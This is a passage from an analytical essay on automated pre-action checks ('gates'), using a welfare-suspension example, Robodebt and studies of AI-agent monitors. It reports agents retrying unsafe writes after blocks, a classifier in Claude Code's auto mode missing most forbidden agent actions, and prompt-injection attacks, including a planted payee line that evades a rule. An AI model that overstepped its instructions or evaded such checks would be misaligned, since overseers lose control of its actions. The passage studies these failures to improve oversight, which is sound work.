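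The agency's appeals are probably also in a separate table, so the short instruction above works only if something keeps the count of open appeals on the case record up to date. Otherwise, the program that registers appeals and the one that suspends payments must both lock the claimant's case first, so that the second waits for the first to finish and then finds its entry. The agency therefore can't close the gap by changing the gate alone, because the fix also depends on the appeals software.

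A gate that runs on a different system from the payments has a similar weakness. In one arrangement, the software checked with a separate service that an action was authorised, then made the change without checking again. Forced changes led to unsafe writes in 9.1% of attempts, all when someone withdrew the authorisation just after the check. Zheng, Long and colleagues suggest that the system making the change should verify the decision as part of the write, for example by checking a token issued by the authorisation service.

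The version guard's safety also depends on who supplies the version number. With proposals from three small language models, the guard permitted unsafe writes in 4.9% of cases when it used the number in the model's request. In 43.7% of its proposals, one model gave a different number from the one it had read, and this sometimes happened to match the record's new version. When the software recorded which version the model had read, there were no unsafe writes. A gate should not take its facts from the party it is checking. The airline gates that relied on the booking record and ignored the customer's claims followed the same principle.

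An agent may still have outdated information about a case after the guard correctly blocks its write. When the models received only a notice that the version had changed and could read a possibly outdated copy of the data, they retried the unsafe write after 48.2% of blocks. When they received the failed condition and the current value, they retried after 1.6%. The guard would still have to block every retry, so more informative messages reduce the number of blocks needed but don't replace the guard.

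### Approvals that wait for hours or days

Human approvals create the longest gaps. Bhadane and colleagues describe an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves a $4,800 claim, but a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200 before the payment goes out. The approval was valid when the agent gave it but does not cover the revised claim.

A gate can easily catch that case by comparing the new amount with the limit just before payment. The caseworker's finding of 15 May is harder to check, because a gate cannot repeat a judgement about hardship. Suppose the caseworker found no hardship for a parent with one child, and on 18 May the population register adds a second child to the household. On 20 May the finding is still in the file, so it still satisfies the gate's rule that a finding must exist. The gate can usefully test only whether the facts behind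 the finding have changed.

To allow this, the agency has to store those facts with the finding. The record might list one child, rent of 600 euros, savings of 2,000 euros and the version of the rules that applied. If any of these changes, the finding lapses and the gate refers the case back to a caseworker. In the design by Bhadane and colleagues, a lapsed allowance stays invalid even if the old value returns, since the intervening change might have mattered. The log also has to record an approval's expiry as an event, so that anyone replaying the decision later can tell whether the approval was still in force.

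*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) uses an example about support tickets to show that the gate must check the approval and its facts as a pair. In the welfare case, the finding of 15 May concerns one child, and nobody has withdrawn it. On 19 May a caseworker makes a second finding, for two children, but withdraws it the next morning after noticing a mistake. A gate might check separately whether some finding is still in force and whether some finding matches the current household. The 15 May finding passes the first test and the 19 May finding passes the second, so the gate allows the suspension although no valid finding covers this household.

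Another option is to keep the facts from changing while approval is pending. Peng suggests reserving part of a shared budget until a reviewer has decided, so that nobody else can spend it. This works for things the organisation controls. The welfare agency can reserve money, but it cannot stop a claimant from appealing or having a child, so it has to check those facts again.

Bhadane and colleagues tried their design on 42 invented cases replayed from a script. In 15 of these, a later change invalidated an approval. The design held back 14 of the affected actions. The other had already gone out when the change arrived, so the system could only compensate for it. A comparison system that checked each proposal only once let all 15 through. With the improvement, the number of proposals sent to a human reviewer rose from 5 to 14 of 43.

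The comparison system could not have caught a later change, and the researchers wrote both the rules and the cases, so these figures show how the design works but do not measure how well it would perform in an agency. The researchers acknowledge that a gate that simply rechecked the current rules before acting could have detected many of the same changes. Storing the facts has the clearest advantage for judgements such as hardship, which a gate cannot recheck.

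In a separate set of five cases with many irrelevant changes, a version that treated every change to a case as important made 74 repeat decisions, all unnecessary, while the version with a list of relevant facts made none. But if the list leaves out a fact that mattered, the approval stays in force after a change that should have ended it.

Some relevant facts never reach a register, such as an eviction notice that a claimant receives two days after the caseworker's finding. An expiry date on findings is a crude remedy. If findings lapse after seven days, the agency limits how long an unrecorded change can go unnoticed, but caseworkers have to repeat many findings where nothing has changed. The payment system must also check the expiry date when it stops the payment. Otherwise a finding could pass the gate's check at noon and expire at six in the evening, and the suspension would still go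 ahead at midnight.

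## Rules that omit the case or misstate the law

The gate can allow unlawful suspensions even if every suspension passes through it and every record is true when the payment stops, because its rules may omit the case or misstate the law.

The gate may have no rule for some situations. Suppose that after a flood, the government orders that nobody in the affected district may lose a payment for three months. The gate tests only income, notice, appeals and hardship, so it treats a suspension in that district like any other. Rule coverage is the share of forbidden actions reaching the gate that some rule addresses. If 40 of the suspensions proposed in a month are unlawful, and rules address all but the 10 that are unlawful only because of the flood order, rule coverage is 75%.

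A rule can also cover a situation but misstate the law. For example, the law might forbid a suspension while an appeal is pending, and the programmers might have the gate check for an open entry in the appeals register. If the agency closes the entry when its own review ends, even when the claimant has taken the case to court, the gate will treat a pending appeal as finished.

Steps that are each permissible can add up to something the law forbids. Suppose the law limits suspensions of payment to 60 days a year, and the system proposes three of 30 days each, with fresh notice every time. Each suspension passes the validator's checks, but the person goes 90 days without payment. Writing a rule for each dangerous sequence is impractical in a large system, since 20 operations can form 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered sequences of three. Ravindran and Deochake reduce the number by writing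 rules about kinds of steps, such as access to credentials followed by communication with an outside service. The agency could go further and limit the total number of days without payment, which would cover every sequence of suspensions that breaks the limit, including those nobody anticipated.

A correct rule may also never run. The programmers write the flood rule in a new file, and nobody adds it to the list of files that the gate loads. An official who reads the rule set will find the flood rule and assume the residents are protected.

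### Why careful drafting cannot complete the list

More careful work would prevent some omissions, but even exhaustive testing covers only the known categories and cannot add one that nobody has thought of. The gate's rule for suspensions has five yes-or-no tests, counting each month's income separately. A computer can try all 32 combinations of results almost instantly and confirm that only one leads to an approval. None of these combinations involves the flood, because the rule does not test the claimant's district.

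The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the same difficulty for lawmakers, using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general language "open texture" and gave two reasons why drafters cannot remove it. First, they cannot foresee every combination of facts. Second, because they did not foresee the toy car, they never decided whether quiet in the park matters more than the children's enjoyment, so closer study of the rule will not reveal such a decision.

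Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, objected that even the plain cases depend on the rule's purpose. He imagined citizens who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but whoever wrote the rule probably did not mean to exclude it. If Fuller is right, a gate can make mistakes even where the wording seems clear.

Lawmakers leave "undue hardship" vague on purpose, but open texture also affects words that look exact, such as "income". Suppose a claimant orders heating oil for several neighbours in March and April, and their money passes through her bank account. The register records it as income of 1,500 euros for each month. A caseworker would probably ask whether this was really her income. The gate treats this unforeseen case like an ordinary wage, comparing 1,500 with 1,200 and finding the income condition satisfied.

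### Incidents in one agent system

There is little evidence on how often unforeseen categories cause trouble in practice. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) provides some from a single system, a personal assistant built on language models. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner messages and digests. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while all its automated indicators showed it was healthy. At the end of the study, the system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks of whether it met its stated requirements.

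In one incident, the agent finished a task and wrote a note about it in a file that it treated as scratch paper but that the software reserved for instructions. Because the file was no longer empty, the software prompted the model to reply with only an acknowledgement if nothing needed attention, and another component removed the acknowledgement before sending the reply. The owner received no answers for 13 hours, although every component worked as its developers had intended.

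Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the existing checks could have caught them. The checks could not have fully prevented any of the 15, but they could have given partial warning of two. In 12, the checks missed the problem because it belonged to a category that no check had covered. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of the same class of failure in 13 of the 15.

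The zero partly reflects how Wu chose the incidents. The list includes only silent failures, so it excludes any problem that the checks caught in time. The zero therefore does not measure how often checks miss faults. The 12 out of 15 is more useful because it suggests that most of these misses came from categories nobody had considered, so more diligent testing of the known ones would not have helped.

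Even that figure comes from one system, and the classification of incidents was not independent, because Wu did it with an AI model that helps to develop and operate the system. The 827 checks ran once a day and when the code changed, whereas a gate would run before each action. A gate might have caught some of these failures earlier, but it too would have needed a rule for them.

Of the 827 checks, 67 had tested nothing for months. Their code was in a field with a different name from the one the checking program read, so the program ran an empty instruction each time and recorded a pass. Wu discovered this only after writing a new check, which did not report a fault that Wu had deliberately created to test it. In an earlier incident, the daily summary counted failed checks but not crashed ones, so it reported that all requirements held.

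Missing permissions can have the same effect. While Wu was investigating a failed backup, the operating system denied some diagnostic programs access to the data they needed. The programs returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. Similarly, if the welfare gate lost access to the register and its query for appeals returned an empty list instead of an error, the gate would count zero open appeals for every claimant.

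### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much damage a rule that misstates the law can do. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government used this automated process to find people it had overpaid in benefits. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's data covered longer periods, typically a year.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the calculation. The process spread a person's annual earnings evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency invited the person to show that the report was correct. If the person did not, the agency demanded repayment of the benefits it attributed to the supposed undeclared income.

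An expert who analysed averaging for the official inquiry points out on Austaxpolicy that this assumption of stable earnings fits students particularly badly. A student might earn A$1,300 a fortnight for six fortnights of summer work and claim benefits for the other 20, truthfully reporting no income. The annual total is A$7,800, an average of A$300 a fortnight. The process would therefore add A$300 of supposedly undeclared income to each of the 20 fortnights, A$6,000 in total, although the student earned nothing in them.

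The same problem arises whenever a person's earnings vary from fortnight to fortnight, because some fortnights must then fall below the average. People tend to claim benefits in those fortnights, when they have little or no work, so averaging makes their accurate reports look false.

A Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the inquiry concluded that the calculation did not follow the method the Social Security Act required and that the results were often inaccurate. The government had already admitted in court that debts based on averaging had no proper legal basis. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) declared a debt decision invalid if the government had relied solely on averaging, without other evidence that the person was likely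 to have earned the same amount each fortnight.

According to the Court, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people. It had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Some of these people had been overpaid, but averaging alone was not a valid basis for a debt decision even in their cases. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) approved a further settlement that included A$475 million in compensation.

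A gate enforcing the scheme's own rule might have looked like this:

```
average = annual_income / 26
allow the debt if  average > reported_income
              and  request_for_evidence = "sent"
              and  accepted_evidence = none
```

For the student in a term-time fortnight, 300 is greater than 0, so the gate would have allowed the debt if the agency had sent its request and received no satisfactory evidence. It would have allowed every debt that the scheme calculated as planned, because its conditions are the scheme's own steps. Even if the tax office's figures were all correct and the software had no bugs, the gate's approval would not show that a debt was lawful. The rule allows debts that the law does not, because an annual total is not enough to establish what somebody earned in a particular fortnight.

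A gate could have enforced the Court's version of the law with one more condition, that the file contain other evidence of constant earnings. The student's debt would have failed that condition. The obstacle was institutional. The Department of Social Services had legal advice from 2014 that averaging might not comply with the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 disclosed neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The Federal Court of Australia noted in 2026 that the government also persisted despite numerous tribunal decisions rejecting averaging as a basis for a debt.

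Australia's welfare system had another wrong rule, income apportionment. When the dates on a payslip did not match the benefit fortnight, the rule divided the wages evenly by day. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) reports that the rule produced unlawful debts of A$4.31 billion, affecting almost three million people. The median debt was only A$330. Few people would go to court over that amount, which may help explain why the practice lasted so long.

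### Testing the rules

Independent drafting offers some protection against misreadings. The welfare agency could have two teams translate the statute separately, then use a solver to look for a case that their rule sets decide differently. If one team treats an appeal as pending until the agency finishes its review, and the other until the court has ruled, the solver can produce a case that exposes the difference. A lawyer can then decide which reading is right.

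Agreement between the teams is weaker evidence, because they may make the same mistake. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with 27 separately written versions of one program. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independent errors would explain. If two teams worked from a departmental memo that endorsed averaging, both would presumably write rules that average. The teams should therefore start from the statute, court decisions and any legal advice.

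The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made several recommendations that would help with this kind of scrutiny. It recommended that the government make the business rules and algorithms of automated decisions available for independent experts to examine, and that proposals to Cabinet include any legal advice on whether the law must change first. Reviewers depend on receiving such material. In April 2017 Australia's Ombudsman concluded that Robodebt was operating consistently with the legislation, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

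Once the agency has a rule set, it needs test cases whose correct answers somebody has worked out from the law. To see how sensitive those cases are, testers can use mutation testing, in which they make small changes to a copy of the rules and check whether any case then gives a different result. Here the agency has only two cases for the notice rule. The gate should block a suspension after nine days and allow one after 18 days.

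| Deliberate change to the notice rule | Do the two cases reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Delete the rule | Yes, the gate now allows the nine-day case |
| Change 14 days to 21 | Yes, the gate now blocks the 18-day case |
| Change 14 days to 13 | No |
| Change "at least 14 days" to "more than 14 days" | No |

Adding cases at 13 and 14 days would reveal the last two changes. The agency would then know that its tests can detect small errors in the notice period, but the expected answers could still be wrong. A good set of tests for Robodebt would have caught a programmer dividing annual income by 25 instead of 26, and so would have helped to preserve the unlawful rule.

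The people who write the test cases should also be different from those who write the rules. In one of Wu's incidents, a component searched for a file in three wrong locations. All the tests passed because they used the same mistaken layout as the code, and the fault went unnoticed for five days.

Mutation testing is done on a copy, so it does not show that the live gate runs the rule. To test that, the agency can propose a forbidden action and see whether the gate blocks it. For example, it could propose suspending a dummy account nine days after notice every morning. The account has to be a dummy because the suspension will take effect if the rule is not running.

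This method exposed the 67 empty checks, and Wu now requires it for every new check. It has also exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text. In a larger exercise, Wu staged 16 faults, 10 copied from past incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The system detected all 16 only after Wu added more checks. A block in such a test shows that the rule ran and stopped that case. Somebody still has to think of the case, so an agency that has overlooked the flood order will not stage a suspension in the flooded district.

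### Blocking unlisted cases

The welfare gate already rejects any suspension that does not meet its listed conditions. This default does not help the claimant in the flooded district, whose suspension meets them all. To block unfamiliar cases, the gate must also be able to detect them.

The agency could list the types of income, household and benefit that its lawyers have considered, and have the gate block any case with a type not on the list. If the register labels the neighbours' heating-oil money "other transfer" and the list omits that label, the gate will stop the suspension. An approval would then show that the fields the gate reads contain nothing unlisted. It would still show nothing about the flood unless the gate also read the claimant's district and the agency had listed the districts where suspensions remain lawful.

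Default-deny can also determine which side loses when evidence is missing. Under Robodebt, the government went ahead with a debt unless the recipient produced satisfactory evidence against it. Under default-deny, the government could not have done so without evidence of the person's fortnightly earnings.

The gate also blocks many lawful actions. Suppose the system proposes 500 suspensions a day, 50 of them contain something unlisted, and two of those 50 are unlawful. The gate prevents two unlawful suspensions and delays 48 lawful ones. Reviewing all 50 at 20 minutes each would occupy about two full-time caseworkers. If a delay lasts ten days and the average payment is 900 euros a month, the agency would pay about 14,400 euros to people who are no longer entitled for each day's delayed suspensions, although it might recover some of it later.

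Ravindran and Deochake encountered a similar trade-off when they used rules to decide which tools an AI agent should have. They tested 16 tools, half of them malicious versions of real ones. Their logic program classified 88% correctly using the tools' descriptions, their calls to the operating system and their observed effects. Adding evidence from the source code helped the program find more of the dangerous behaviour, but also made it block more of the harmless tools that had powerful functions.

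Frequent blocking also creates pressure to weaken the list of approved types. If "other transfer" accounts for most of the delays, a manager may add it to the list, and the gate will then allow every unusual payment that the register puts under that label. As with failing closed, the harm is greater if the gate controls outgoing payments.

A blocked case therefore needs to go to somebody who can decide it. A caseworker can find out what the heating-oil money was for and recognise a situation the rules do not describe. People can also notice unforeseen problems. In Wu's system, a person reading the output discovered roughly 70% of the silent failures, though Wu cautions that the owner may have been unusually attentive.

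The gate refers only the cases it blocks. The suspension in the flooded district passes every test, so no caseworker sees it. The agency could also send caseworkers a random selection of approved suspensions, with each claimant's whole file as well as the gate's log. A caseworker might then notice the address and remember the flood.

Correcting one case does not correct the rule. Wu reports that operators repaired a missing instruction in one program, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same fault into eight others. Faults that the operators began scanning for automatically across the whole system had not recurred by the end of the study, which lasted only eight weeks. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a comparable system for legal errors, which would identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials.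 In the welfare agency, a caseworker who restores one flooded claimant's payment should be able to trigger a change to the rule set, because the gate will keep approving suspensions for the claimant's neighbours until the rules change.

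## Measuring how many forbidden actions pass

The overall false-negative rate *m* is the share of forbidden actions that take effect. Forbidden actions take effect when they bypass the gate, when no rule covers them, or when the validator misjudges them, sometimes because of false data. An agency can calculate *m* if it knows how often each failure happens.

Let *a* be path coverage, *b* rule coverage, and *c* the share of covered violations that the gate judges correctly. The gate stops a forbidden action only if the action reaches it, a rule addresses the action and the judgement is right, so

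m = 1 − a·b·c

With a = 0.95, b = 0.90 and c = 0.98, m is about 16.2%, or roughly one forbidden action in six. Out of 1,000 unlawful suspensions, 50 bypass the gate, no rule covers 95 of the other 950, and the gate wrongly allows 17 of the remaining 855. Correcting every error in the existing rules and data would remove only 17 of the 162 misses.

The three failures don't have to be independent, but the agency has to measure each share among the forbidden actions left after the previous step. Path coverage measured over all actions can be misleading. Suppose 5% of all suspensions bypass the gate, but these include a fifth of the unlawful ones, because employees mostly go around the gate in irregular cases. Then *a* is 0.80 for forbidden actions, and *m* rises to 29.4%.

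A stress test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how the factors combine. In its auto mode, a classifier built on a language model decides whether an action may go ahead without asking the user. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that 115 of the 142 actions that should have been blocked went ahead, or 81%. Many of the 142 never reached the classifier, and it missed 70.3% of those that did. These figures imply that 91 reached the classifier and that it blocked 27. Path coverage was therefore about 0.64, b·c was about 0.30, and their product is 0.19.

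Anthropic had reported that the classifier missed only 17% of real actions in which the model overstepped its instructions. The stress test used constructed scenarios that varied the risk and how specific the request was. Part of the difference may come from this choice of cases, since a false-negative rate depends on the set of forbidden actions tested. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested, but this compares the mode with users who click through prompts and doesn't give a value for m.

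### The share of allowed actions that are forbidden

The people affected by allowed actions may care more about a different figure, the chance that an allowed action was forbidden. Let *q* be the share of proposals that are forbidden and *f* the share of permitted proposals that the gate blocks. Out of N proposals, qN are forbidden and qmN of these take effect. The other (1 − q)N are permitted, and (1 − q)(1 − f)N of these take effect. The forbidden share of everything allowed is therefore

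qm / (qm + (1 − q)(1 − f))

With 100,000 proposed suspensions, q = 1% and f = 2%, the numbers are as follows. "Allowed" includes suspensions that bypass the gate.

| | Allowed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forbidden** | 162 | 838 | 1,000 |
| **Permitted** | 97,020 | 1,980 | 99,000 |
| **Total** | 97,182 | 2,818 | 100,000 |

About 0.17% of the suspensions the gate allows are unlawful. The gate wrongly blocks only 2% of lawful proposals, but 70% of its blocks are mistakes because lawful proposals are 99 times as common as unlawful ones.

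The result also depends heavily on q, and 1% may be too low. American officials review decisions to deny, terminate or suspend benefits under SNAP, the national food assistance programme. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* gives a national error rate of 44.5% for fiscal 2023, counting faults in the decision, the notice or the procedure. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases. If 44.5% of the system's proposed suspensions were unlawful, 11.7% of those allowed by the same gate would be unlawful, or 3.3% if the rate were 17%.

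These are error rates for decisions that states had already made, so they are only a rough guide to what an automated system would propose. They also vary widely between agencies. In fiscal 2024 the rate was 18.4% in Idaho and 82.3% in Georgia, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*. New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* gives the state's goal for fiscal 2025 as 1%.

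### Why 99.8% does not justify a single suspension

In the example with q = 1%, an official could defend a suspension by pointing out that 99.8% of allowed suspensions were lawful. The gate contributes little to that figure, because 99% of the proposals were already lawful. The figure also averages over very different cases. The 95 unlawful suspensions that no rule addresses might all come from the flooded district. Every approval there would be wrong, and the official could still quote 99.8% to each of those claimants.

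The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a similar problem in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. Any given spectator probably didn't pay, yet it seems wrong for the organisers to win a claim against one of them on that evidence alone, because the same evidence applies equally to the people who did pay.

The agency has to justify the suspension from the claimant's own records, because the law in the example sets conditions on this claimant's income, notice, appeals and hardship, and the 99.8% figure is not evidence about any of them. The size of the figure still matters, since the risk of error is much smaller at 99.8% and no evidence removes all doubt. The error rate can help a court decide how much weight to give the gate's check of those records.

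### What the block log leaves out

Suppose the agency reviews all 2,818 blocks and finds that 838 were correct. It then knows how often a block is right, as the comparison with the benchmark's answers showed for the airline gates, but it still doesn't know m. The log of blocks would be the same if the system had proposed only those 838 unlawful suspensions and the gate had missed none, or if it had proposed 8,380 and the gate had missed 90% of them.

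A change in the number of blocks is just as ambiguous. If blocks for short notice fall by half, the system may have improved, or the notice rule may have stopped running. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a gate for AI agents, recommends using allow and block rates to find cases worth investigating. For estimating error rates, it recommends examples with known answers or independently judged samples. It applies the same caution to a trial policy that runs alongside the active one, since the two policies can agree and both be wrong.

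The misses are among the suspensions that took effect, so reviewers need a random sample of those. They should draw it from the payment system's records, because the gate's log would omit the 50 unlawful suspensions that bypassed the gate. They should judge each case from the full file and the law, without relying on the gate's result. If 0.17% of the sampled suspensions were unlawful, the agency can estimate that about 162 of all 97,182 were. Adding the 838 correct blocks gives 1,000 unlawful proposals and an m of 16.2%.

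### How large the sample has to be

If reviewers find no violations in a random sample of n actions, the true rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper limit is the rate p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations on more than 30 patients without complications. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of suspensions are unlawful, the agency needs to sample about 3,000 suspensions and find no violations. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take one caseworker about 125 working days.

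The agency in the example would almost certainly fail this test, and should, because its true rate is 0.17%. A sample of 3,000 would contain about five unlawful suspensions on average, and the chance of it containing none is below 1%. If reviewers found exactly five, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 0.05% to 0.39%, so even reviewing 3,000 cases gives only a rough estimate.

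Smaller samples are enough when failures are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that if a quarter of audited items fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At the welfare agency's rate, the same chance requires about 2,760 audits. The paper lets auditors choose most cases for their importance or apparent risk, but recommends choosing some at random so that the organisation can track trends. Auditors who examined only suspicious cases might find more violations, but they couldn't work out the overall rate.

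The agency can combine the two approaches by sampling some groups more heavily and weighting the results by each group's size. In the example, 1% of the suspensions that bypass the gate are unlawful, compared with 0.12% of those it allows. Each review of a suspension that bypassed the gate is therefore about eight times as likely to find a violation.

The rule of three also assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the caseworkers recognised only half of the unlawful suspensions, finding none in 3,000 reviews would support an upper limit of 0.2%, not 0.1%.

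### Late answers and limited reviewers

Often nobody knows the right answer when the reviewer opens the file. A bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains weeks later. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, studied how this affects a system that approves low-risk payments, blocks high-risk ones and sends the rest to analysts. The system may automate a range of risk scores only if random audits of earlier payments in that range support it:

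upper limit on the past error rate + L × average age of the evidence ≤ permitted error rate

Here L is the fastest rise in the error rate that the bank is prepared to assume. The bank must assume some limit on how the error rate can change. Deng proves that without one, the same past data are compatible with every current automated action being right or every one being wrong.

On one day in a set of online payments, the system had 6,643 audit results for a low-risk range. They were 15 days old on average, and 85 were frauds. The upper limit on the past error rate was 1.906%, just under the permitted 2%, and L was zero, so the system could approve payments in that range. It approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments and sent 490 to analysts, who also had to audit 308 of the approved ones. Fraud later turned up in 1.48% of the approved payments. If the bank had allowed for a rise in the error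 rate of even 0.007 percentage points a day, the range would have failed the test.

Across the whole test period, the system automated 84.4% of these payments when L was zero and 5.4% when L allowed for a rise of 0.05 points a day. However, in a simulation where the true rate had risen slightly above the limit, a system that made no allowance for change wrongly authorised automation in up to 99.96% of trials.

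Delays in learning the outcome also reduce the usable evidence. In a set of card payments, the system had enough evidence to automate an action 25.4% of the time if results arrived at once, but only 2.9% of the time if they took seven hours. Auditing more payments helps only up to a point, since the audits use the same analysts whose time automation is meant to save. For the online payments, with a three-day delay, analysts had to review the following shares of all payments:

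| Share of payments audited at random | Total share reviewed by analysts |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

With too few audits, there is too little evidence that the system's approvals are safe, so it has to send more payments to analysts, but too many audits also take up analysts' time. Deng simulated the audits and delays on public datasets, with no real analysts, so the best audit rate for an actual bank could be quite different.

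The welfare agency faces longer delays. If a tribunal takes nine months to decide an appeal, its decision is about the rule set from nine months earlier. Caseworkers can judge a sample much sooner, but they may share the agency's misreading of the law, such as Robodebt's use of income averaging. The agency could use the caseworkers' judgements to notice changes and the tribunal's decisions to check the caseworkers.

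### Measured trade-offs for AI agents

Several research groups have measured both kinds of error for checks on AI agents. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) tests five general rules on recorded runs. Each rule requires earlier approval for one type of risky action, such as a payment, a deletion or a message to an outsider. In the main benchmark, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. At least one rule fired in 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks and in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%).

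The rules fired so often partly because, in that benchmark's recordings, the user sets a task at the start and then has no chance to approve anything. A rule that required approval before a payment therefore fired on every payment. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

A rule that fired only if the payee had not appeared earlier in the account's records raised fewer false alarms. It flagged 24% of harmless banking runs, compared with 44% for the rule that fired on every payment, but it also flagged fewer attacks (70%, compared with 79.2%). That comparison included only 25 harmless banking runs, but false alarms also fell in 700 harmless runs from a wider range of models.

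When the researchers planted a line that made the attacker look like a known payee, the new rule missed 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They closed this gap by accepting a payee only from the result of a lookup that the agent had actually made, which did not change the rates of detection or false alarms. A false-negative rate measured on old attacks can therefore be far too low once attackers know the rule.

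If 1% of runs were attacks, a gate using the general rules would stop 701 attacks and about 29,000 harmless runs out of 100,000 runs. Blocking that many harmless runs would make the gate unusable, even though about 99.6% of the runs it allowed would be harmless. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing runs for human review but not for blocking. They did not run any agents, so the replay can't show how an agent would have responded to a block.

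False positives depend on other activity in the system as well as on the rule. Zheng, Long and colleagues tested the version guard on a database while 16 other programs made changes at random times. As the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%, the guard's unnecessary blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts. The guard was the same throughout, so a value of f measured on a quiet test system may not hold in a busy office.

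### Deciding what counts as a violation

All these rates assume that somebody can tell which actions were forbidden. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared two ways of scoring 2,160 runs of customer service agents for an airline and a shop. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, while a language model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the conversations. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it assessed a run twice, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of runs. It passed 92.3% of the runs that the benchmark failed.

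Im and a colleague then independently assessed 120 of the runs. At first they agreed in 65% of cases on whether the agent had complied with the policy. They met to clarify the criterion, judged the runs again, and agreed in 74%. Outsiders might have agreed even less often. None of the automatic methods matched their final verdicts on compliance better than labeling every run compliant.

The human reviewers confirmed 11 runs in which the agent changed data when the policy forbade any change. The table shows how several methods handled these runs and the 55 runs the reviewers considered fully correct. The simple check only compared whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred.

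| Method | Forbidden changes passed, out of 11 | Correct runs failed, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, without the policy | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple check | 0 | 2 |

An agency that used the first judge to review its sample would find almost no violations and conclude that its gate was excellent. If it used the stronger model with the policy, it would conclude that most lawful actions were violations. The simple check did well on these runs, but it requires knowing in advance whether a change is due, and it missed 25 runs in which the agent made an expected change wrongly or at the wrong time.

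Im also tested gates in which a language model checked each change, and found no significant reduction in forbidden changes. In one run, the gate rejected a legitimate change to an order five times because it received only the first 800 characters of the record, and the order's status started at character 950. The judge passed this run too because the conversation was polite, so a review that relied on the judge would also have missed the false positive.

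Human reviewers also make mistakes, and when violations are rare, even a small error rate matters. If reviewers wrongly judge 1% of lawful suspensions to be unlawful, a sample of 3,000 will produce about 30 false findings alongside the five real ones. A second reviewer can check those 35 cases, but nobody will re-examine a violation that the first reviewer missed. The agency can estimate how often reviewers miss violations by adding files to the sample that its lawyers know to be unlawful, although these will cover only the kinds of violation the lawyers have thought of.

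Part of the disagreement is about the standard. Im's two reviewers agreed to judge the final state, so an agent that broke a rule and then corrected the result counted as compliant. The welfare law makes 14 days' notice a condition, so a suspension after nine days is unlawful even if the claimant's income was too high all along. The two SNAP figures differ for a similar reason, since the 17% figure includes only wrong decisions, while the 44.5% figure also includes faulty notices and procedures. The agency has to choose its definition before it draws the sample so that it can't later pick the one that gives the better result.

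Im suggests turning each clause of a policy into a separate test and marking the parts that need interpretation. For the welfare agency, reviewers should nearly always agree about dates and appeals but may often disagree about hardship. Suppose they agree on four violations in a sample of 3,000 and are divided over 60 hardship cases. The violation rate is then between 0.13% and 2.1%, depending on how those 60 are decided. A larger sample would not narrow this range, because the number of disputed cases would grow in proportion. Somebody with the authority to interpret "undue hardship" would have to decide them.

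## Pre-action checks in share trading and hospital prescribing

Brokers and hospitals have for years run automatic checks on share orders and prescriptions before they go through, and the public evidence of how these checks fail is unusually good. Regulators have published detailed accounts of trading accidents. Thousands of hospitals have tested their systems with drug orders known to be dangerous, which avoids most disputes over what counts as a violation.

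### What American brokers must check

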